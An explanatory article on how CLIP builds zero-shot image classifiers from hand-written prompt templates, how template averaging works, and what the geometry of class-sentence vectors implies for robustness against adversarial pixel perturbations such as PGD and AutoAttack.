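# Hand-written prompt templates for CLIP image classifiers and their robustness

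## How CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with sentences

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network, released by OpenAI in 2021, that scores how well an image and a piece of text match. It is often used to classify images. The user writes one sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose sentence matches the image best. Such a classifier is "zero-shot", meaning that nobody has to collect labelled training images for the task. The sentences normally come from a template, a fixed sentence with a slot for the class name, and the default template is "a photo of a {class}". People wrote these templates by hand, and other wordings, such as "a picture of a {class}" or the class name alone, also give a working classifier. Researchers have therefore asked how much the wording matters, both on ordinary images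 and on images that somebody has tampered with.

CLIP is old for its field but still widely used. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026) lists image generators, language models that accept images, and video and segmentation systems among the software that reuses CLIP's encoders or works with their output. The paper's own zero-shot tests use the hand-written templates from 2021 unchanged.

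### Two encoders and one training task

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length, so pictures and sentences become points in the same space. In ViT-B/16, the standard size that Char and colleagues use as their reference point, each vector has 512 numbers, and the image encoder has 86 million parameters and the text encoder 63 million. The image encoder cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them together. The text encoder reads at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words).

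Training puts matching pictures and sentences close together in that space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021), which introduced CLIP, used 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine similarity between every image and every text in the batch. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A batch yields about 1.07 billion similarities, of which only 32,768 belong to true pairs. The training is called "contrastive" because the loss falls as the network gets better at picking out each image's own text from all the texts in the batch, and each text's own image from all the images.

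Radford and colleagues point out that each batch works like a classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example of each, even though this procedure uses no list of classes. Zero-shot classification makes the same comparison between images and text, but replaces the captions with sentences that name the classes.

### From cosines to a class

Write $f(x)$ for the vector of image $x$, and $g(t_k)$ for the vector of $t_k$, the sentence for class $k$. With $K$ classes, the probability that CLIP assigns to class $k$ is

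$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x),\, g(t_k))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big(\cos(f(x),\, g(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

The exponentials and the division make up the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The number τ is the temperature. Dividing by a small τ is the same as multiplying by a large number, which CLIP learns during training. Radford and colleagues capped this multiplier at 100, and the released code multiplies the cosines by 100.

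Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.28 with the cat sentence and 0.24 with the dog sentence. Multiplied by 100, these become scores of 28 and 24. The softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, and $e^4$ is about 54.6, so the probability of cat is 54.6/55.6, or about 98%. Without the multiplier, it would be 51%. The temperature therefore has a large effect on how confident the classifier looks but doesn't change which class comes first. The 98% also doesn't measure whether the image really shows a cat, because the softmax divides the whole 100% among the listed classes, even if the photo shows a horse.

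The formula has not changed since 2021. Kim and Um (2026) start from it in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, writing the template as a function that maps each class label to a sentence.

### The sentences as classifier weights

The last layer of a conventional image classifier holds one weight vector per class. It multiplies the image's features by each weight vector and picks the class with the highest product. CLIP is also a linear classifier of this kind, with the encoded class sentences as its weights. If the image vector $v$ and the class vectors $w_1, \dots, w_K$ are all scaled to length 1, the score of class $k$ is $100\, w_k \cdot v$. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a network that generates a classifier's weights from text. The user runs it once per class, stores the resulting vectors and applies them to any number of images. *Scaling Full Conformal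 Image Classifiers* (2026) stacks the sentence vectors into a matrix $W^0$ and treats that matrix as the starting classifier.

With two classes, cat and dog, the classifier chooses cat whenever $(w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}) \cdot v$ is above zero, so the boundary between the classes is a flat surface perpendicular to the difference of the two sentence vectors. A new template changes the sentence vectors and tilts that surface, but it doesn't change the image vector $v$, because the image encoder never receives the text. An experimenter can therefore encode a test set once and try a thousand templates on the stored vectors with very little extra computation. If the image encoder maps a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog to the same vector, however, no choice of words will separate them. All of this remains true when the vectors of many templates are averaged, a common refinement,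 because the result is still one weight vector per class.

Classifier weights can also come from labelled images. To make a linear probe, the experimenter freezes the image encoder and trains a linear classifier on its features. When a probe and a zero-shot classifier share an image encoder, the probe gives a rough idea of what the features contain, and the zero-shot result shows how much of it the weights made from text can use. Char and colleagues tested both kinds of classifier. They trained 30 versions of CLIP, combining five sizes of image encoder with six sizes of text encoder, on each of two datasets of captioned images. For most image encoders, zero-shot performance rose with the size of the text encoder, reached a peak and then fell, while the linear probes kept improving or levelled off. The classifiers built from sentences therefore got worse even though the image features had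 not become less useful for classification. Char and colleagues attribute this to overfitting by the oversized text encoder, and they found that stronger regularization of that encoder alone (a penalty on large weights) removed the loss. The experiment shows that the text encoder can reduce accuracy by itself, but the models are small and their training sets tiny next to the original 400 million pairs, so the sizes at which performance peaked may not carry over.

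### Perturbing the image

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone makes to an image to make a classifier get it wrong. People usually don't notice the change. Researchers define "small" with a perturbation budget, ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the most common definition, under which the attacker may not change any pixel by more than ε. Image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so papers write ε as a fraction of that range. With ε = 4/255, each value may go up or down by at most 4.

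Real attackers do not have to follow such a rule; they can put a sticker on the object or swap the whole picture. Carlini and colleagues concede that the setting is highly limited, but defend it because it is exact enough to measure and because a model that fails here will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. A model that withstands attacks in this setting may still fail against more realistic ones.

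Finding a harmful perturbation is an optimization problem. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it. For CLIP the loss is normally the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the true class and $p$ comes from the formula above. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference attack. It runs as follows:

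1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, which tells the attacker whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit (the "projection"), and keep all values in the valid range.
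5. Go back to the second step, typically for somewhere between ten and a hundred rounds.

One round of the attack is $x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\big)$, where $\Pi$ is the clipping. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. In the cat and dog example, the two cosines differ by 0.04, and CLIP labels the image a dog once the attack makes the dog cosine larger than the cat cosine.

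Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They also used the attack in a defense called adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images as the attack produces them.

### When the attack itself is too weak

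A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack was strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size, which can be chosen badly, and its cross-entropy loss. When a classifier assigns nearly all probability to the right answer, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. One classifier with 81.3% accuracy on ordinary images kept 79.7% under an improved PGD with this loss, but other attacks reduced it to about 40%.

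Because CLIP multiplies its cosines by 100, the probability of a wrong class could become small enough to round to zero. This is a risk for images whose cosines are much further apart than those in the cat and dog example, where the wrong class still has a probability of about 1.8%.

Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with all settings fixed in advance. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls. One of these keeps the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients; it tries random changes and keeps those that help. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the package on 49 published models without a random component.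 For all but one, they measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported, and in 13 cases the gap exceeded ten percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses.

### What the attacker knows

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker is assumed to know. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one where the attacker has little or no knowledge and may only be able to submit images and read the answers. PGD is a white-box method because it needs the network's gradients. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, but it is plausible for CLIP because the model's weights are public, and a classifier built on "a photo of a {class}" leaves little else for an attacker to find out.

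An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defense by someone who knows how it works. NIST counts this as a white-box attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen published defenses they attacked, nearly all of which had already undergone some adaptive testing. They concluded that such attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack is therefore a reasonable test of a plain CLIP classifier, which has no defense to adapt to, and a weaker test of one with extra components.

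Attacks on CLIP also differ in whether they use the class sentences. *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes two objectives for the attacker. The first is to push the image vector away from its original position, which requires no text, so the perturbation is the same whatever template the classifier uses. The second is to push the image vector away from the sentence of the true class, so the template's wording affects the perturbation through the loss. The paper's attacker has full knowledge of both encoders but does not know that the defender has replaced the template with learned vectors. The attack is therefore white-box with respect to the encoders but not adaptive to the defense.

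### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack with a stated budget. Croce and Hein tested a conventional ImageNet classifier with adversarial training and found a clean accuracy of 63.4% and a robust accuracy of 27.6% with a budget of ε = 4/255. The paper that introduced the classifier had reported a robust accuracy of 33.4% under a weaker attack. Every robust accuracy figure is an upper limit, because a better attack might lower it, and figures from different attacks are not comparable. Kim and Um report that an earlier defense for CLIP kept 78.8% accuracy on the Caltech101 dataset against a single-step attack with a budget of 1/255, but 26.3% against a 100-step attack with a budget of 4/255.

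Robust accuracy also depends on clean accuracy, because an image that the classifier gets wrong before any attack counts as a failure. Suppose a new template raised clean accuracy from 60% to 66% and robust accuracy from 30% to 33%. Half of the correctly classified images would survive the attack with either template, so the new wording would not have made the classifier more resistant. A template's effect on accuracy therefore has to be measured separately from its effect on robustness.

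## Where the templates came from and how they were chosen

The first system to classify standard image datasets from text alone, as far as Radford and colleagues know, used no template. In *Learning Visual N-Grams from Web Data*, Li, Jabri and colleagues (2017) trained an image network on web photos and users' comments on them to score how well each of 142,806 phrases, one to five words long, fitted a photo. To classify a picture, they scored the bare class names and chose the one with the highest score. The method got 11.5% right on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes of animals and objects. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% four years later, but wording explains little of that gap, because CLIP also had far more training data and computing power, and a newer type of network.

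The idea of putting the class name in a sentence came from work on language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, performs a task by continuing a text that describes it, and its users soon noticed that the description's wording affected the results. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) classified film reviews in a similar way, by adding "It was ___." to the end of each review and comparing the probabilities a language model assigned to "great" and "terrible" in the gap. Radford and colleagues cite both lines of work as precedents for their own templates, and *CHiLS* (2023), a later paper on CLIP's class names, also traces the templates to work on language models.

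### Two reasons for a sentence

Radford and colleagues give two reasons for not using the class name alone. First, a class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for the construction crane and another for the bird, and "boxer" means a dog in a dataset of pets, but a text encoder given only the word could encode it as an athlete. Second, the text paired with an image in CLIP's training data was usually a full sentence and rarely a single word. The template "A photo of a {class}." is more like a caption and indicates that the text describes the content of a picture.

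The default template helps with the second problem more than the first, since "a photo of a boxer" could still describe an athlete. The cranes are a harder case because two classes with the same name produce the same sentence in any template, so the text encoder gives them identical vectors. OpenAI therefore renamed the two classes "construction crane" and "crane bird". For the boxer, it changed the template to "a photo of a {class}, a type of pet."

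### The measured gains

Radford and colleagues found that the default template raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over bare class names, and that averaging 80 templates added another 3.5 points. In later measurements on other encoders, the two steps contributed different shares of the total gain.

Tailored wording and averaging together also gained almost 5 points over bare class names on average across 36 datasets. With bare names, Radford and colleagues needed a bigger model with about four times the compute to gain as much. That is roughly the step from RN50 to RN50x4 in their series of ResNets, an older type of image encoder. Unlike better wording, the bigger encoder requires more computation for every image.

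An average over 36 datasets can hide tasks on which no wording helps. *LiT* (2021) describes a model that resembles CLIP but trains its text encoder to match a fixed, pretrained image encoder. Its developers tried several sets of prompts, including six from CLIP's ImageNet list. Some of their task-specific wordings duplicated the benefit of others, and some did not help. On tasks such as counting objects or judging distances and angles, the models stayed close to random guessing despite extensive work on the prompts.

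### Templates written for one dataset

Radford and colleagues report that naming the general category of the classes in the prompt often helped. They added "a type of pet" for pets and similar phrases for food and aircraft. For satellite images they added the word "satellite", and for datasets that require reading they put quotation marks around the text or number. They give no separate figure for any of these changes.

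OpenAI published the class names and templates for 26 of the 27 datasets in the paper's main comparison, in a file called *Prompts for Image Classification*. Eleven of these datasets have one template, and the other 15 have between 2 and 48. The table compares some of these template lists with the single templates that many later papers copied from the code of CoOp, an early method for learning prompts.

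| Dataset | OpenAI's templates | CoOp's template |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | "a photo of a {class}, a type of pet." | the same |
| Food101 | "a photo of {class}, a type of food." | the same |
| FGVC Aircraft | "a photo of a {class}, a type of aircraft." and a version with "the" | "a photo of an aircraft {class}." |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | "a centered satellite photo of {class}." and versions with "a" and "the" | "a centered satellite photo of {class}." |
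| Describable Textures | 8, including "a photo of a {class} pattern." | "a photo of a {class}, a type of texture." |
| Stanford Cars | 8, including "a photo of my dirty {class}." and "i love my {class}!" | "a photo of a {class}." |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 48, including "a video of a person practicing {class}." | "a photo of a person doing {class}." |

The templates for handwritten digits and German traffic signs put the class name in quotation marks, as in `a photo of the number: "7".` This may help because people tend to quote visible writing when they caption a picture, though Radford and colleagues don't test that explanation. Some entries hardly count as templates. For KITTI, a set of street scenes, the template is an empty slot and the classes are whole sentences, such as "a photo i took with no car."

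The class names took as much work as the templates. The traffic sign dataset came without usable names, so OpenAI's researchers wrote descriptions such as "red and white circle 20 kph speed limit", which describes the sign's appearance as a plain label such as "speed limit 20" would not. In the satellite dataset, a class of residential buildings became "residential buildings or homes or apartments". In a dataset of facial expressions, the class for happiness has two names, "happy" and "smiling". Part of the effect attributed to "the prompt" in a published result may therefore come from the class names, which can differ between classifiers that use the same template.

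The templates also vary from paper to paper. *ProCAP* (2026), which presents a method for learning prompts, uses hand-written templates of the same kind, but it omits "a type of pet" for pets and uses "a photo of a {class} texture" for textures. One of its two templates for SUN397, a dataset of scenes, is "an indoor scene of a {class}", although the classes include beaches and badlands. *ProCAP* does not test template combinations exhaustively and leaves a systematic study of sensitivity to wording for future work. A "hand-engineered" baseline may thus use different sentences in different papers, even on the same dataset.

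### The 80 ImageNet templates

OpenAI published the 80 ImageNet templates separately, in a notebook (a document that mixes code and commentary). Many describe a photo's quality or how it shows the object: "a bad photo of a {class}.", "a cropped photo of the {class}.", "a photo of many {class}." Others describe the object depicted in another form, such as a sculpture, a tattoo, graffiti or "a {class} in a video game."

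OpenAI's researchers say in the notebook that they built the list by intuition and trial and error, using the ImageNet training set, and added to it over about a year. They wrote some templates for ImageNet-R, a separate test set of paintings, toys, origami and other renditions of ImageNet classes. To their surprise, these templates also raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos.

They edited the class names in the same way, concentrating on the classes that CLIP misclassified most often. They changed "nail" to "metal nail" because CLIP interpreted "nail" as a fingernail. They renamed "red wolf" to "red wolf or maned wolf" because the class seemed to contain many mislabelled pictures of maned wolves. With ViT-B/32, the smallest of OpenAI's vision transformers, the edited names raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.5 points over the original ones, about as much as Radford and colleagues gained from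 the default template. The wolf edit fits the classifier to an error in the dataset, so it would be useless or even harmful on correctly labelled pictures of red wolves.

### How a search reduced 80 templates to seven

After fixing the list of 80 for the paper, OpenAI's researchers looked for a smaller set with a procedure called sequential forward selection. It starts with the single best template. It then tries adding each of the others, keeps the one that improves the combined classifier most, and repeats this until no addition helps. The search stopped after seven templates, which it chose in this order:

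1. "itap of a {class}."
2. "a bad photo of the {class}."
3. "a origami {class}."
4. "a photo of the large {class}."
5. "a {class} in a video game."
6. "art of the {class}."
7. "a photo of the small {class}."

Such a search needs only about 600 trials, but there are about 3.2 billion ways to choose seven templates out of 80, so it may miss the best set. Each template after the first is chosen for what it adds to those already in the set, so "a origami {class}" need not be a good template on its own.

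"Itap" stands for "I took a picture", according to *zero shot metadata* in the documentation of open_clip, an open-source version of CLIP's code. People who post their photos to a Reddit forum of that name begin their captions with it, as in "itap of the taj mahal". The template imitates a caption that a person might have written, which could be why the search picked it first. OpenAI's researchers don't explain why it came first. They note that the other six templates include two sizes, a difficult view and three "abstract" versions of the object, but say they haven't studied the matter in any detail.

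According to the notebook, the seven templates do slightly better than all 80, especially with smaller models. That is weak evidence by itself, since the search selected them for their accuracy. *Scaling Language Image Pre Training* (2023) provides a better check because its CLIP-style models, trained on partly masked images, played no part in the search. It used the seven templates and reports that all 80 gave similar results but ran more slowly. The open_clip documentation still lists the 80 as the choice for best accuracy, but gives no measurement to support this.

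People have since used the seven templates on datasets other than ImageNet. *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge* (2025) combines them with one dataset-specific template from CoOp's code, making eight for each of 11 datasets. On satellite images, the classifier for "forest" is therefore made partly from "a origami forest." and "a forest in a video game." A code example in open_clip's documentation applies the seven to medical scans, which produces "a origami brain MRI." According to a comment in the code, the templates work for specialized classes too, but the example doesn't measure accuracy. The search chose these templates for ImageNet, so its result is little evidence of how well they work on scans.

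### How the averaging works

To combine several templates into one classifier, OpenAI's code does the following for each class:

1. Put the class name into every template and encode each sentence.
2. Scale each sentence vector to length 1.
3. Average the vectors.
4. Scale the average to length 1.
5. Store the result as the weight vector for that class.

In symbols, if $u_{k,1}, \dots, u_{k,M}$ are the scaled vectors of class $k$ under $M$ templates, then

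$$\bar u_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} u_{k,m}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\bar u_k}{\lVert \bar u_k \rVert}$$

where the double bars stand for length. Take two templates and vectors with only two numbers. Suppose the cat sentences have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. Their average is (0.7, 0.7), which has a length of about 0.99, and scaling it gives (0.707, 0.707). An image with the vector (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.8 with the first sentence and 0.6 with the second. Its cosine with the stored vector is 0.707, or the average of the two cosines divided by 0.99.

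The second scaling keeps the comparison between classes fair. The more the vectors of a class's sentences differ from one another, the shorter their average. If the dog sentences had identical vectors, their average would already have length 1, and without step 4 the cat class would lose 1% of its score only because its sentence vectors differ. For a cosine of 0.28, that is a loss of 0.0028, or 0.28 after CLIP multiplies by 100, which could change the result when two classes have close scores.

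Using more templates adds work only when building the classifier. For the 1,000 ImageNet classes, seven templates produce 7,000 sentences to encode and 80 templates produce 80,000, but each new image needs only 1,000 comparisons either way. This is why Radford and colleagues call the gain "free".

One could instead run the 80 classifiers separately and average their probabilities. An average of cosines equals, up to scaling, a single cosine with an averaged vector, but no single vector reproduces an average of softmax outputs. The computer would therefore have to store 80,000 vectors, compare every image with all of them and compute 80 softmaxes per image.

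For ImageNet and ViT-B/16, those comparisons take about 41 million multiplications per image, instead of half a million with averaged vectors. The image encoder takes roughly 17 billion, because it applies most of its 86 million weights to each of 196 squares. Averaging the vectors therefore saves well under 1% of the work when every image is new. The saving matters more to someone who has already stored the image vectors and only needs to classify them.

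The two methods can also disagree. Suppose three templates give cat a lead over dog of 2, 2 and −5 points after multiplying by 100. The average lead is −0.33, so a classifier that averages scores picks dog. The probabilities of cat are 88%, 88% and 0.7%, which average to 59%, so a classifier that averages probabilities picks cat. Averaging vectors behaves like averaging scores, apart from the second scaling, so one badly wrong template can outweigh two that are moderately right.

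### Labelled images behind a "zero-shot" classifier

OpenAI's researchers used labelled images to choose which templates to keep, although building a classifier from the templates involves no training on the task's images.

Radford and colleagues write in their paper's limitations section that, although they emphasize zero-shot performance, they "repeatedly queried performance on full validation sets to guide the development of CLIP." They concede that these sets often contain thousands of labelled examples, which nobody would have in a true zero-shot situation. They also admit that their collection of 27 datasets was assembled somewhat haphazardly and developed alongside CLIP. The passage concerns CLIP's development as a whole and doesn't single out the templates. According to the notebook, the researchers adjusted the ImageNet templates and class names by checking them against the training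 set.

"Zero-shot" therefore accurately describes how the computer builds the classifier, since no labelled image of the task changes any weight directly, but it is less accurate about how people found the text. The text determines the classifier's weights, so labels that guide the choice of words also influence the weights, though they convey much less information this way than in ordinary training.

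Ordinary overfitting is probably a minor part of the problem. At an accuracy of around 70%, the standard error on 50,000 images is about 0.2 points, so a gain of 3.5 points on ImageNet is far too large to be due to chance. It is less clear whether someone with a new dataset could find an equally good set of templates. With 100 labelled images, the standard error is about 4.6 points, and most differences between sensible templates would be hard to detect. With no labelled images, the user can only guess or borrow templates that OpenAI tuned on other data.

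The default template depends least on this kind of tuning, because it assumes only that the images are photos. "A type of pet" requires knowing what the dataset contains, which a user normally does. "A toy {class}" and "a black and white photo of the {class}" reflect knowledge of what ImageNet contains, and are of doubtful use for aircraft photos. The seven-template set depends on labels most directly, because a search selected it by accuracy. Papers often call all of these classifiers "zero-shot" when comparing them with learned prompts, whose developers state how many labelled images they used.

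## What the geometry says a change of wording can do

CLIP chooses between two classes by comparing the image vector with the difference between their sentence vectors, and an attacker alters the pixels to change the result of that comparison. Algebra gives an estimate of how much a new template could help against an attack, and the estimate is low for a standard encoder. The same algebra explains why templates that look almost identical can classify images differently.

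### How far an attacker can move the margin

Let $z$ be the vector of an image whose true class is $y$, and let $w_k$ be the sentence vector of class $k$, all scaled to length 1. The margin over a rival class $j$ is the difference between the two scores:

$$m_j = z \cdot w_y - z \cdot w_j = z \cdot (w_y - w_j)$$

CLIP classifies the image correctly when the margin is above zero for every other class. In the cat and dog example, the margin is 0.28 − 0.24 = 0.04.

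The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the pixels, which moves $z$. For a small perturbation, $z$ moves by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the encoder's Jacobian, a table of slopes that holds the rate at which each number in $z$ changes with each pixel value. For ViT-B/16 the table has 512 rows and 150,528 columns, because an image has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. The margin then changes by

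$$\Delta m_j \approx (w_y - w_j) \cdot J\delta = \big(J^\top (w_y - w_j)\big) \cdot \delta$$

The vector $J^\top (w_y - w_j)$ has one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the slope of the margin with respect to that value. To lower the margin as far as the budget allows, the attacker moves every value by the full ε, downward where the slope is positive and upward where it is negative. Each move lowers the margin by ε times the size of the slope, so the total shift is

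$$\varepsilon\, \lVert J^\top (w_y - w_j) \rVert_1$$

where the L1 norm, written with the double bars and the subscript 1, is the sum of the absolute values. Call this norm the sensitivity of the margin. By this estimate, the attack succeeds if ε times the sensitivity exceeds the margin for at least one rival. The template appears in the formula only through $w_y - w_j$, while $J$ belongs to the image encoder.

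The following numbers are invented, except for the margin of 0.04, which comes from the earlier example. The budget is ε = 1/255, or about 0.0039.

| Classifier (invented values) | Sensitivity | Shift | Margin after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | 100 | 0.39 | −0.35 |
| Standard encoder, favorable rewording | 50 | 0.20 | −0.16 |
| Robust encoder | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The rewording halves the sensitivity, which is a large effect for a change of a few words, but the attack still succeeds easily. It would fail only if the sensitivity were below 10.2 or the margin were about ten times as large. Rewording is more likely to matter with the robust encoder. At a budget of 4/255, the shift grows to 0.078 and the attack succeeds, but a rewording that halved the sensitivity to 2.5 would cut the shift to 0.039, just enough for the attack to fail.

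A sensitivity of 100, spread over 150,528 pixel values, is an average slope of only 0.0007. If all slopes had the same size, moving every value up or down at random by 1/255 would typically shift the margin by about 0.001. An attacker who chooses each direction so that every change pushes the margin the same way shifts it nearly 400 times as far.

### What cancels and what remains

If a template adds the same vector $s$ to the sentence vector of every class, every score changes by the same amount, $z \cdot s$, and the difference $w_y - w_j$ stays the same. The predicted class, the margin and the sensitivity therefore do not change.

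CLIP complicates this slightly by scaling every sentence vector to length 1, which could shrink some classes more than others. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, prove that no image changes its nearest text when all text vectors move together in a direction perpendicular to the differences between them. The vectors' lengths stay equal, so scaling shrinks every difference by the same factor. They moved text vectors this way to bring them closer to the image vectors, which lie in a separate region of the space, and accuracy stayed the same. Predictions became more stable against noise added to the text vectors. Since the move leaves the differences unchanged apart from this scaling, it should not protect against an attack on the pixels.

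CLIP's sentence vectors have a large part in common. In *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the average cosine between the class vectors of CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 everyday categories, and found values from 0.70 to 0.78 depending on the encoder. With ViT-B/16 it was 0.76, so about three quarters of each vector's squared length is common to all classes. Random sentences from Wikipedia also had high cosines with one another, so the template isn't the main cause.

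A template can change classification only by affecting some classes differently from others. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) studied how far a sentence vector splits into a sum of parts, such as one for the context and one for the object. They prove that the split is exact only if the difference between two sentences doesn't depend on the words they share. If templates and class names combined this way, "a photo of a" and "a picture of a" would produce the same classifier. Trager and colleagues plotted the vectors for those two openings combined with three nouns. The six vectors formed a roughly regular prism, with only a short distance between the two openings. This suggests that such a swap mostly adds a small shared vector, though the plot covers only six sentences.

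The split is less exact when the added words change what a class name means. "A type of pet" should move the vector for "boxer" away from athletes, while "beagle" has no second meaning. This changes the difference between the two vectors, so a dataset-specific template can correct errors that the default template makes.

Only the direction of the difference vector $w_y - w_j$ matters for an attack. By the estimate above, the largest budget an image survives is its margin divided by its sensitivity, and doubling the vector's length doubles both. A new wording therefore helps only if it turns the vector in a way that reduces the encoder's sensitivity to the pixels by a larger proportion than it reduces the margin. People cannot tell from a sentence whether it will do this, because the effect depends on the encoder and the image. OpenAI's researchers chose their templates for accuracy on unaltered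 images.

The same reasoning limits how much wider spacing between class vectors can help. Li and colleagues found that a network adversarially trained to match CLIP's closely packed vectors learned slowly, and that spreading the vectors out to an average cosine of 0.20 to 0.25 removed most of the problem. But their image network could adapt to the new targets. With a fixed encoder, stretching all the differences between class vectors equally would raise the margins and the sensitivities together.

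### Published measurements of margins and template bias

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared bare class names with full templates on 11 datasets in *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP*. The templates raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 64.0%, but 4.9% of all images went from right to wrong, so about 6.8% must have gone from wrong to right. On the satellite images of EuroSAT, 9.8% went from right to wrong and accuracy fell by four points. Across the 11 datasets, the templates changed whether the answer was right for more than a tenth of the images while raising average accuracy by less than two points, so they clearly don't just add a shared vector.

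Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to a bias, which they measure as the cosine between an image and the template with its slot left empty. They sorted the EuroSAT images by this cosine into groups of 400 and found a correlation of 0.9 between a group's cosine and its accuracy. This correlation is weaker evidence than the count of changed predictions. A high cosine with the empty template raises the scores of all classes, and if it raises them equally, the prediction stays the same. Images that resemble "a centered satellite photo" may also be clearer examples of their classes. Averaging over groups removes most of the variation between single images, which tends to make a correlation look stronger.

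In *TIMA*, Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured margins on an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP model under attack with a budget of 8/255. They define the margin the other way round, as the rival's score minus the true class's score, so a higher number means a worse error. This margin correlated at −0.69 with the similarity between the two classes' sentence vectors. They conclude that similar classes suffer more from the attack. A simpler, geometric explanation is that the two scores can never differ by more than the distance between the two sentence vectors, so errors between similar classes have to be small in this measure, however easy they are to cause.

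### Why averaging templates doesn't block gradients

A prompt ensemble that averages text embeddings is still a single linear classifier on top of the image encoder, so an attacker computes the same kind of gradient whether the weights came from one template or from 80. The averaging adds no randomness and no non-differentiable step. Averaging the templates' probabilities instead would make the classifier nonlinear, but an attacker could still compute its gradient.

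An ensemble can have a lower sensitivity than its templates. Apart from the final scaling to length 1, its margin is the average of their margins, but its sensitivity is at most the average of their sensitivities, because slopes with opposite signs cancel. Suppose two templates both have the invented margin of 0.04 and sensitivity of 100, with slopes of equal size at every pixel value. Averaging them changes nothing if the slopes also have the same signs. If the signs are opposite at pixel values that account for a quarter of the sensitivity, the ensemble's sensitivity is 75, and a budget of 1/255 can still shift the margin by 0.29.

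Text vectors are also of limited use for filtering attacked images. In *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) project the attacked image vector onto the space spanned by the text vectors to remove distortions unrelated to the classes. If that space contains every text vector used for classification, the removed part has a dot product of zero with all of them, so the projection by itself can't change the ranking of the classes. Any benefit must come from leaving out some text directions or from the method's other steps, which compare several crops of the image with several descriptions of each class.

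### Where the estimate breaks down

The sensitivity is calculated from slopes at the original image, and those slopes change as the pixels do. With a sensitivity of 100 and a budget of 4/255, the formula predicts that the margin will shift by 1.57. A shift that large is impossible if the two sentence vectors have a cosine of 0.76. The vectors are then 0.69 apart, so the margin can't go below -0.69, and a margin that starts at 0.04 can fall by at most 0.73.

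Ma and colleagues bound the error by assuming that the encoder's slopes change at a limited rate. The error then grows at most with the square of the perturbation's size, so a perturbation four times as large can produce 16 times the error. They measure size by the L2 norm, the ordinary length of the perturbation, rather than by a limit on each pixel value.

The estimate can also be too low. PGD recalculates the slopes after every step and may find steeper directions, so an image that is safe according to the estimate may still be misclassified. The attacker can target any rival class, too, and a wording that makes a cat harder to misclassify as a dog may make it easier to misclassify as a fox. Guaranteeing robustness would require an upper bound on the sensitivity at every point within the budget, and such bounds take a great deal of computation for large networks.

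### Guarantees when the wording can change

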